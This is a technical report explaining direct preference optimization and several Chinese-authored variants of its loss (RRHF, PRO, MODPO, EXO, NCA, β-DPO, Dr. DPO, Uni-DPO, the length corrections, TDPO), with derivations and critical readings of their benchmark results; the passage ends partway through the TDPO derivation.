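# Chinese variants of direct preference optimization since 2023

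## Direct preference optimization and what counts as a Chinese variant

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and measures the change against a frozen copy of the model from before the training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford introduced it in May 2023, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Lambert recalls, in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, that it took people until about that autumn to find data and settings that worked. DPO then spread quickly. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) report in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that by early 2024 nine of the top ten models on Hugging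 Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models, used DPO somewhere in their training.

The core of DPO is four lines of code, so a researcher with a modest budget can change one, rerun the training and publish the result. Researchers in mainland China and Hong Kong have published many such changes. Most try to fix a specific weakness in the original loss, and those weaknesses are easiest to see from the derivation.

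### Preference pairs and the pipeline DPO replaced

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Preference training comes next and relies on comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an expert answer.

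DPO trains on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a standard source, contains about 170,000 dialogues that each end in such a pair. Humans can label the preferences, but most recent DPO training uses labels from a strong language model.

To turn comparisons into something a computer can optimize, both RLHF and DPO borrow the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response depends on the gap between the scores:

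$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give even odds. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, and the DPO derivation depends on this.

RLHF fits the scores explicitly. Developers take a copy of the fine-tuned model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train this reward model until its scores reproduce the judges' choices. Then they train the policy (the model they want to improve) by reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO shifts the policy towards answers that score well.

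Without a constraint, the policy would drift into text that the reward model scores unreliably, or settle on a single high-scoring answer. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference model, normally the fine-tuned model that the policy started as. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this distance. It is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. The coefficient beta ($\beta$) sets the weight of the penalty.

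All this is expensive. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four models in memory at once for classic RLHF, against two for DPO. One of the four is a critic, a network that PPO needs to estimate how good a partial answer is. (GRPO, a later reinforcement learning method, drops the critic and compares each answer with others for the same prompt.)

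### From the objective to the loss

The derivation starts from exactly the objective that PPO pursues:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Write the KL term out as an average log-ratio, flip the sign and divide by beta. The task becomes minimizing the average of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

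If the denominator were a probability distribution, this average would itself be a KL divergence, and the best policy would simply equal the denominator. It does not sum to one, so divide it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$. That gives the solution in closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\Big)$$

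The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward. The smaller beta is, the faster this factor grows. If one response scores half a point above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 1.6 when beta is 1, and about 150 when beta is 0.1.

Nobody can use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could conceivably write. The trick is to read the equation backwards. Take logs and solve for the reward:

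$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now substitute this into Bradley–Terry. The term with $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, both responses answer the same prompt, and only the difference between the rewards matters, so the term cancels. Replace the ideal policy with the one in training, ask it to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss:

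$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big], \qquad \hat r_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)} \quad \text{for } i = w, l$$

The implicit reward $\hat r$ is beta times the log-ratio of policy to reference model. It replaces a separate reward network, which is why the original paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this substitution loses no generality, because for any reward function, some policy's implicit reward produces the same preferences and the same best policy.

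The gradient (the direction in which training moves the parameters) raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes are scaled by the same weight, $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The weight is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the model learns the correct order. The paper's main text gives the weight correctly, but its appendix reverses the sign. Without the weight, training can make the model degenerate.

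### One pair, worked through

In an example with beta at 0.1, the original default, the log-ratio partway through training is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response, and about a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one.

The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, about 0.47, and the gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.5)$, about 0.38. At the start of training, when the policy and reference were identical, the margin was 0, the loss was 0.69 and the weight was 0.5. Training has made some progress on this pair, but the gradient weight is still fairly large.

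If beta rises to 0.5 and the log-ratios stay the same, the margin becomes 2.5, and the loss and the weight both fall to about 0.08. The same movement away from the reference model is now enough for the pair to count as nearly learned, which is how a high beta keeps the policy close to that model.

The first DPO experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In direct comparisons, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. These results showed that DPO performs at least as well as PPO on small models and simple tasks. DPO's derivation identifies the best policy for a given reward under the Bradley–Terry model. It doesn't establish what a finite training run on a fixed set of preference pairs will produce, although people sometimes assume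 it does.

### Where the variants find fault

A judge labels a whole response as better or worse, and DPO applies that label to every token. In the example, DPO raises the probability of each token in the chosen response with the same coefficient, 0.1 × 0.38, whether the token carries the answer or is a comma. This may do little harm in conversation. But when a long mathematical solution is rejected for one slip near the end, DPO lowers the probability of the correct steps along with the wrong one, a limitation that Xiao and colleagues single out for complex reasoning.

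The credit assignment problem is working out which tokens or steps deserve credit or blame. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, argue that even winning responses contain low-reward tokens and that treating all tokens alike adds noise. They also concede that DPO does some credit assignment by itself, as its inventors later showed. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much comparing smaller units than whole responses can add.

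A second problem with DPO is response length. A response's log-probability is a sum over tokens, so longer responses contribute more terms. Park and colleagues, also at Stanford, measured the effect on models with 2.8 billion parameters. In the Helpful and Harmless data, preferred answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a gap of about 5%. Yet the models they trained with plain DPO wrote answers twice as long on average as those in the data, which the small bias in the labels can hardly explain alone.

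A different Liu and Bai, with colleagues (2024), attribute length sensitivity to the loss in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probability of each response and find that the less probable response, usually the longer one, has the larger derivative. This proves less than it seems to, because the gradient reaches the network's parameters through log-probabilities, where the two responses have equal weight. The longer response does still contribute more token terms.

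In the original DPO recipe, both responses in a pair come from the reference model, but in practice developers reuse public datasets written by other models. In both cases the data is offline, meaning the pairs stay fixed while the policy changes. Training therefore keeps correcting mistakes the policy may no longer make and doesn't address new ones. PPO is on-policy, so it trains on fresh samples from the current model. Lambert says DPO's performance ceiling is slightly lower as a result, but lists simplicity, stability and quick iteration as its advantages.

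DPO also uses the same beta for every pair in the dataset. Rafailov's group used 0.1 in general and 0.5 for summaries. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested different values on a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33% when the two responses were close in quality, but raising beta tended to help when the rejected response had been replaced with a much weaker one. Real datasets contain both kinds of pair, so any single value is a compromise.

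One odd defect of DPO is that the chosen response can become less likely during training. If the log-ratios in the example were −1 and −6 instead of +2 and −3, the margin would still be 0.5. The loss and the weight would not change, because they depend only on the gap between the log-ratios, but the policy would be only 37% as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response. Since probabilities sum to one, any probability the two responses lose goes to other responses that nobody labelled.

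Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is benign when the probability moves to a response with a similar meaning, and catastrophic when it moves to something worse. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. In one set of runs, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and moved much of it to "Yes".

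In a less artificial experiment, researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to prefer some refusals over others on unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The effect was strongest when the model's internal representations of the two responses were similar. Removing such pairs from the data worked better than adding a term to the loss to keep the chosen response's probability from falling. This is a reason to expect less from any variant that tries to fix the problem through the loss alone.

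### Which papers count as Chinese

A published change to DPO's loss, unit of comparison or training loop counts as a Chinese variant if the paper's first or corresponding author works at an institution in mainland China or Hong Kong. The corresponding author is responsible for the paper and is usually a senior member of the team. The definition uses institution rather than nationality because papers list authors' institutions on the first page but not their nationalities, and guessing nationality from surnames would include a large share of American machine learning research.

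Some variants are clearly Chinese. Wu and Xie's paper has a first author and two corresponding authors from the University of Science and Technology of China, and its only other institution is Alibaba. The length-desensitization paper comes from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan.

SimPO is the case that people are likeliest to get wrong. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and use the average log-probability per token as the reward, with a required margin $\gamma$:

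$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta(\ell_w - \ell_l) - \gamma\big)\big], \qquad \ell_i = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{|y_i|} \quad \text{for } i = w, l$$

SimPO's use of average log-probability accounts for response length and matches how the model generates text, since no reference model is present then. After DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. Meng and colleagues report gains over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares answers to 805 questions. They are from the University of Virginia and Princeton, so SimPO is an American method. This report includes it because it is the foreign counterpart of several Chinese methods, and the Shanghai and Meituan group copied its experimental set-up.

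Papers with authors both inside and outside China need more care to classify. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which presents the TDPO method, has co-authors at Microsoft Research AI4Science and University College London. Its first author and one of its two corresponding authors work at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; the other corresponding author is in London. The paper counts as Chinese under either part of the rule.

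TIS-DPO also counts as a Chinese variant under the same rule, but the case is less clear. Its first author belongs to Tsinghua University in Beijing but did the work as an intern at Apple. One corresponding author is at Tsinghua and the other at Apple, and Apple employs nine of the twelve authors. The paper is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese laboratories do with their own money and computers.

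Institutions in Singapore do not count as Chinese here. Two surveys with the same main title, though not variants themselves, show how similar collaborations can be classified differently. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* by Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) has its first and corresponding authors at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and most of the others at Zhejiang University, Tsinghua and Alibaba. The survey by Xiao and colleagues is led by Zhejiang, with Nanyang among the co-authors. A method from the second team would count as Chinese, but one from the first would not. Any rule will misclassify some collaborations, so a conclusion that depends on one borderline paper deserves little trust.

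### Changed practice and incremental gain

A variant changed practice if people other than its authors used it to train a released model, if the maintainers of widely used training software built it in, or if others reused the data that came with it. A model its authors released themselves does not qualify, nor does code in their own repository. Citations aren't enough either, because a later paper may cite a method only as a baseline to outperform. The software condition is the easiest to meet, since adding an option to a library takes little work. Use in a released model is stronger evidence, because an option's presence in a library does not prove that anyone uses it.

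An incremental gain is a small improvement on the authors' own benchmarks, with no sign that the method has been used outside later papers' comparison tables. *TGDPO* (2025), which proposes a competing token-level method, includes TDPO in one such table and finds that it performs very close to plain DPO on chat benchmarks. This is evidence against TDPO as a way to raise scores, but it comes from a rival. Zeng and colleagues were also aiming for a better balance between preference alignment and variety in the output, which win rates on chat questions barely measure.

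The two labels don't cover every case. A method may report a large gain but not change practice because no one uses it. Others may adopt a method with only a slight measured advantage because it saves memory or is simple to run.

New variants of DPO warrant initial scepticism. Lambert judges that the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data, yet researchers have kept publishing many papers that make minor changes to it. Still, changes to the loss do sometimes reach released models. Liquid AI, an American company, used a length-normalized form of DPO to train its LFM2 models in 2025.

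## Variants that change the loss on whole responses

Many Chinese variants still compare whole responses and change only the formula that turns a comparison into a loss. The oldest of these formulas slightly predates DPO.

### Ranking several answers at once

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, proposed a ranking loss at Alibaba in April 2023, a month before DPO appeared. They wanted the effect of PPO without its four models. For each prompt they collect several responses from any source (the model itself, ChatGPT, human writers), and a reward model or human judges rank them. The policy then scores each response by its average log-probability per token:

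$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RRHF}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\ p_i - p_j)\; -\; \log \pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{best}} \mid x)$$

The loss adds a penalty whenever a worse response scores higher than a better one, and the penalty falls to zero once the order is right. The last term is ordinary fine-tuning on the best response. Because there is no reference model, it is mainly this term that keeps the policy fluent.

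The team trained Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, on the Helpful and Harmless prompts. RRHF reached an average reward of −1.03, the same as PPO, and −0.96 with a different way of sampling responses. The same reward model ranked the training responses and graded the results, so these scores mostly show that RRHF can optimize a given reward model. In the human comparison, which is better evidence of quality, RRHF won 27 times against PPO, lost 25 and tied 48, so it roughly matched PPO while using far fewer resources.

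Two months later Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, extended the idea at Peking University and Alibaba. Their method, PRO, uses the same per-token score $p$ and numbers the responses from best to worst:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PRO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{p_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} e^{p_i}}\; -\; \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)$$

PRO first contrasts the best response with all the others. It then drops that response, contrasts the second-best with the rest, and continues down the list. An optional refinement uses reward scores to penalize near-ties less than clearly worse responses. With only two responses, the first term becomes $-\log\sigma(p_1 - p_2)$, which is SimPO's loss without its scale and margin. Chinese groups had therefore published a length-normalized score that needs no reference model about a year before SimPO.

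PRO's experiments used LLaMA-7B and, unlike RRHF's, separate reward models for training and evaluation. On the original pairs, PRO scored 55.4, DPO 52.8 and RRHF 52.3. When the researchers added a third response from ChatGPT to each prompt, PRO led DPO by 68.0 to 64.1. When the third response came from Alpaca, DPO was slightly ahead, 59.3 to 58.7, although the paper describes PRO as consistently better. Replacing Alpaca's responses with ChatGPT's raised PRO's score by about nine points and DPO's by about five, more than switching between the two losses did in any of these comparisons. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) cites both RRHF and PRO.

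### Two objectives in one loss

Ranking responses from worse to better requires a single scale, but safety training often needs separate scales for helpfulness and harmlessness, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request may also be the most harmful. The usual solution is to train one reward model per objective, combine their scores in a weighted sum, and rerun reinforcement learning for every set of weights.

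Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, removed the reinforcement learning. Their method, MODPO, came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory in October 2023. Suppose one objective, such as helpfulness, has preference pairs and weight $w$, and the other has a trained reward model $s$ and weight $1-w$. DPO's identity between reward and policy holds for any reward, including the weighted sum of the two. Solving that identity for the helpfulness reward and substituting it into Bradley–Terry gives

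$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{w}\Big[\hat r_w - \hat r_l - (1-w)\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)\Big]\right)\right]$$

The intractable $Z(x)$ cancels just as it does in DPO. The new term is a margin for each pair, set by the second objective. If $w$ is 0.5, the gradient weight at the start of training is 0.12 when the safety model scores the more helpful answer two points below the other, and 0.88 when it scores that answer two points above. Plain DPO would start both pairs at 0.5.

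The team trained a series of models, each weighting helpfulness and harmlessness differently, on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset that labels the two separately. In the test with simulated feedback, MODPO balanced them at least as well as multi-objective RLHF, generally scoring higher on helpfulness and slightly lower on harmlessness. MODPO also beat two simpler uses of DPO: mixing the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and averaging the parameters of two separately trained models.

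The saving in computation is the better-supported result. With MODPO, each safety model took 4.0 GPU hours to train, compared with 13.8 for RLHF, and each model for long-form question answering took 9.4, compared with 34.0. The evaluation used reward models and GPT judges but no human raters. MODPO also inherits the assumption that people's competing values combine as a weighted sum.

### The direction of the KL divergence

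MODPO changes the reward but keeps DPO's method of fitting a policy to it. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) criticize that method in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*. Most of them work at Tsinghua University, and one works at the Beijing company Zhipu AI. Their argument depends on KL divergence being asymmetric.

Maximizing the RLHF objective means minimizing $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*)$, the reverse KL from the policy to the ideal policy, which penalizes the policy for writing things the ideal policy would rarely write. The team prove that DPO, once generalized to many responses with graded rewards, minimizes the forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \| \pi_\theta)$, which penalizes the policy for missing anything the ideal policy might write. A network flexible enough to match $\pi^*$ exactly would reach it under either objective. A real network can't,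 so under forward KL it tends to spread its probability over several good answers and everything between them, while under reverse KL it can settle on one of them.

Their method, EXO, reverses the divergence. For a single pair, let $p = \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$ be the policy's implied probability that the chosen response is better, and let $\varepsilon$ be a small allowance for error in the label:

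$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{EXO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[p \log \frac{p}{1-\varepsilon} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{\varepsilon}\right]$$

The gradient of this loss with respect to the margin is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong have little influence, whereas in DPO they have the most. EXO also stops widening the margin at a finite value, where $p$ equals $1-\varepsilon$, while DPO keeps widening it.

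The proof applies in the limit of infinitely many responses sampled from the reference model. It doesn't cover a dataset with two responses per prompt, so support for the pairwise loss has to come from experiments. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred EXO's output to the dataset's chosen summaries 55% of the time, compared with 30.5% for DPO and 52% for PPO. When a reward model supplied graded scores, EXO reached 64% and DPO 41%.

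Gaps that large may partly reflect a weak DPO baseline. In the first DPO experiments, DPO scored about 61% on a similar test, ahead of PPO. Those experiments used a larger model and a somewhat different comparison, so the figures don't directly contradict each other. But the main EXO comparison used the same beta for both methods, which may not suit both losses equally well.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

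DPO can make the chosen response less probable, a problem called likelihood displacement. This is a particular risk in mathematics, where a wrong solution often shares most of its text with the right one, so lowering the probability of the wrong solution can also lower that of the right one.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, tried to fix this in the loss itself. Their method, NCA, also from Tsinghua, starts from a guessing game about a single response: did it come from the ideal policy or from the reference model? For preference pairs the game leads to

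$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}} = -\log\sigma(\hat r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(-\hat r_w) + \log\sigma(-\hat r_l)\big]$$

NCA compares each implicit reward with zero, the reference model's own level, instead of with the other response's reward. In the earlier example with beta at 0.1, DPO raised the chosen response's likelihood with a weight of 0.38 whether its log-ratio was +2 or −1. NCA's net upward weight is 0.18 at +2 and 0.29 at −1. It reaches zero when $\hat r_w$ is about 0.69, and above that NCA lowers the response's likelihood.

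Chen and colleagues also propose InfoNCA, which extends DPO to several responses with graded scores. It has the same formula as the generalized DPO that Ji and colleagues criticize for minimizing the wrong divergence. The two papers appeared in the same month and share a senior author. Their experiments conflict less than their theories do. With four responses per prompt, InfoNCA scored 7.63 on MT-bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten, compared with 7.34 for DPO. In their EXO experiments, Ji and colleagues also found that four responses helped the generalized DPO, but eight made it worse.

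NCA's strongest results are on reasoning tasks. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced UltraInteract, a dataset of about 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and used it to train the Eurus models. Both that paper and the NCA paper compared DPO with NCA on this dataset.

| Starting model | Experiment | Before | After DPO | After NCA |
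|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Chen and colleagues | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | Chen and colleagues | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |
| Eurus-7B | Yuan, Cui and colleagues | 46.5 | 44.5 | 48.1 |
| Eurus-70B | Yuan, Cui and colleagues | 57.1 | training failed | 59.0 |

The figures are average scores over eight tests in the first two rows and twelve in the others. In three of the four rows, NCA improves on the starting model by less than two points, so most of its lead over DPO comes from DPO making the model worse. DPO cut Eurus-7B's score on LeetCode programming problems from 20.0 to 8.3, and in the 70-billion-parameter run the implicit rewards fell towards minus infinity.

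Yuan, Cui and colleagues tracked rewards during training. The rewards for chosen solutions fell below zero under DPO but kept rising under NCA and KTO, an American method that trains on single answers labelled good or bad. Methods with higher final rewards also had higher test scores. The researchers suggest that lowering the probability of one acceptable answer does little harm in chat, where a prompt has many, but more in mathematics, where a problem has few correct solutions and a vast number of wrong ones. This is plausible, though a correlation across three algorithms is weak evidence. The two sets of experiments also share a dataset and two authors, so they aren't independent evidence. DPO did improve Eurus-7B on the tests that allowed several attempts with feedback, from 28.4 to 32.4 in mathematics.

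The NCA team suggests that DPO may be the better choice for ordinary chat. An outside developer added NCA to TRL, a popular training library, early on.

### How much each pair should count

Another group of variants leaves the loss mostly intact and adjusts the influence of each pair. Wu and colleagues had found that the best beta depends on how far apart the two responses are. Their β-DPO sets a new value for each training batch:

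$$\beta_{\mathrm{batch}} = \beta_0\big[1 + \alpha(\bar M - M_0)\big]$$

Here $\bar M$ is the average margin between implicit rewards in the batch, $M_0$ is a running average over earlier batches, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly beta responds to the difference between them. With $\beta_0$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 0.5, a batch whose margin is 0.4 above the running average gets a beta of 0.12. A filter also gives less weight to pairs whose margins are far from the average, because a pair with a huge positive margin is probably uninformative and one with a huge negative margin is probably mislabelled.

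The team reports improvements of more than 10% on models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They set beta from the average margin of each batch because training became unstable when every pair had its own beta. In randomly drawn batches of 64 pairs, the size they used, the average margin varies only an eighth as much as individual margins, so beta changes little from batch to batch. The filter may therefore account for a good part of the gain.

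Labelling errors are the subject of a companion paper. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, separate two kinds of noise. One is low-quality text in the data behind the reference model, and a smaller beta helps with it because the policy can move further away. The other is a pair with its labels the wrong way round. When the researchers flipped 40% of the labels in a film-review task, lowering beta didn't restore DPO's performance. Their answer, Dr. DPO, takes one more line of code:

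$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Dr.\,DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)}{\beta'}\right)\right]$$

Dr. DPO becomes ordinary DPO when $\beta'$ is very large. When $\beta'$ is 1, the loss averages the probabilities of the recorded preferences before taking the log, so a few very improbable labels no longer dominate. Suppose a batch has two pairs with margins of 0.5 and −3, so the policy disagrees with the label on the second. DPO gives them gradient weights of 0.38 and 0.95, while Dr. DPO gives them about 0.70 and 0.13.

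The paper's formula uses the nearby reweighting of the data that makes the current policy look best. This lets training ignore flipped labels, but it may also ignore correct labels that the policy hasn't learned yet. The paper describes the method as the opposite, optimizing against a worst case. That description comes from distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to cope with any data distribution close to the observed one. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same theory to users whose preferences differ from those in the training data.

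A policy's own margin can't distinguish a mislabelled pair from a difficult one. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-DPO*, therefore bring in an outside score. Their method comes from the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus and several other Chinese universities, and they presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by two weights:

$$w_{\mathrm{qual}} = \sigma\big(\eta(S_w - S_l)\big), \qquad w_{\mathrm{perf}} = \big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\ell_w - \ell_l) - \tau\big)\big]^{\gamma}$$

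The first weight grows with the difference between the quality scores $S$ that a strong model or human judges gave the two responses. The second shrinks as the policy's per-token preference for the chosen response, $\beta(\ell_w - \ell_l)$, passes a threshold $\tau$. As in SimPO, $\ell$ is a response's average log-probability per token. The team set $\gamma$ to 3, which gives a pair two units below the threshold about 400 times the weight of a pair two units above it. A small extra term raises the probability of a chosen response only if its quality score is high and the policy is less likely than the reference model to write it.

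β-DPO and Uni-DPO disagree about what a good pair is. Wu and colleagues call closely matched responses high-quality and informative, and Peng and colleagues call them ambiguous and give them less weight. Both can be right about their own data. A careful human choice between two similar answers carries information, whereas a small difference between two automatic scores may be noise.

Uni-DPO's main comparisons start from the Llama-3-8B base model after supervised fine-tuning. On AlpacaEval 2, Uni-DPO's length-corrected win rate was 23.8%, compared with 19.4% for SimPO and 15.5% for DPO. Its lead over SimPO was only half a point on Arena-Hard, a set of harder chat prompts. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact formatting instructions, Uni-DPO's strict score was 38.1%, while SimPO and DPO both scored 40.5%.

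In mathematics, the team trained Qwen2.5-Math, a family of models from Alibaba, on 20,000 problems. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39.1 over eight tests before training, 51.6 after DPO, 53.7 after SimPO and 56.8 after Uni-DPO. The paper says the benefit grows with model size, but this is true only in comparison with the untrained model. Uni-DPO's lead over SimPO shrank from 3.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 3.1 at 7 billion. Over a third of the 3.1-point lead comes from one 40-question competition test, on which the model trained with Uni-DPO solved four more questions than the one trained with SimPO.

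The 12-point gain from plain DPO also shows that DPO doesn't always damage reasoning, which limits what one can conclude from Eurus. The Eurus runs started from models already trained on correct solutions, while the Qwen runs started from a base model with more room to improve. Removing Uni-DPO's extra likelihood term lowered scores by only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.6 on Arena-Hard, which fits Razin and colleagues' finding that such terms help less than better data does.

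### Correcting for length

DPO's implicit reward adds up one log-ratio per token, so small changes per token can add up to a large reward for a long response. Suppose training raises every token's log-ratio by 0.01 in both a chosen response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 200. The sums rise by 3 and 2, so with beta at 0.1 the reward margin grows by 0.1, even though the change per token is the same in both responses. If chosen responses are usually longer, training can easily reduce the loss by making long responses more likely.

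*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) presents SamPO, which keeps DPO's sum of per-token log-ratios but computes it over the same number of tokens for both responses. If one response has 200 tokens and the other has 300, SamPO draws 200 of the 300 at random, which removes the difference in reward caused by length alone. Averaging over all tokens would also remove it, but would shrink the rewards, so beta would need a new value. SamPO doesn't need a new beta, but it adds some randomness and, in this example, ignores a third of the longer response in each pass.

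LD-DPO, the length-desensitization method from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, is less drastic. It counts tokens in full up to the length of the shorter response and multiplies the log-probabilities of the remaining tokens by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 0.5 would halve the false margin in the example. An answer that is longer because it contains more can still get some credit for the extra tokens, but developers have to choose the factor.

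Iterative length-regularized DPO, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, puts a price on length. It subtracts $\alpha|y|$ from the reward that the policy should maximize, and the usual derivation then gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\big]$$

When the chosen response is longer, the added term accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from that pair and more from pairs where the chosen response is shorter. The term is MODPO's margin with brevity as the second objective. The Stanford group that measured DPO's length bias had proposed the same term a few months earlier.

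In Uni-DPO's ablations, length normalization mattered much more for the version trained from the Llama-3 base model than for the one trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences. Removing it lowered the base version's AlpacaEval 2 score from 23.8% to 5.2%, slightly below the model's score before any preference training, while removing either of the two new weights lowered the score by at most about four points. For the Instruct version, removing length normalization changed the result by only 0.2 points.

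## Token-level variants

Length corrections change how many tokens count, but they still treat every token in a response alike. Some token-level variants instead add a constraint at each position in the text, and others give each token its own weight in the DPO loss. A preference pair carries only one label for two whole responses, so any information about individual tokens has to come from another source or be assumed. Token-level terms also appear in variants for models that read images, but they are easier to understand in text.

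### TDPO and the advantage of a token

Most later token-level papers compare their methods with TDPO, by Zeng and colleagues. TDPO treats generating a response as a series of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus every token generated so far, the action is the next token, and each token receives a reward, which may be zero. A response's total reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards.

$Q(s,z)$ is the expected total reward if the model writes token $z$ in state $s$ and the reference model finishes the response. $V(s)$ is the average of $Q$ over the tokens the reference model might write next. The advantage, $A = Q - V$, is how much better a token is than that average. Suppose a correct answer to a word problem is worth 1, and the reference model has a 40% chance of reaching it when halfway through. If writing "paid" next raises the chance to 70%, that token has an advantage of 0.3,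 and if writing "owed" cuts it to zero, the advantage is −0.4.

In every state, TDPO looks for the policy that picks tokens with a high advantage without straying too far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

This is the RLHF objective with one token in place of a whole response, so the same algebra gives

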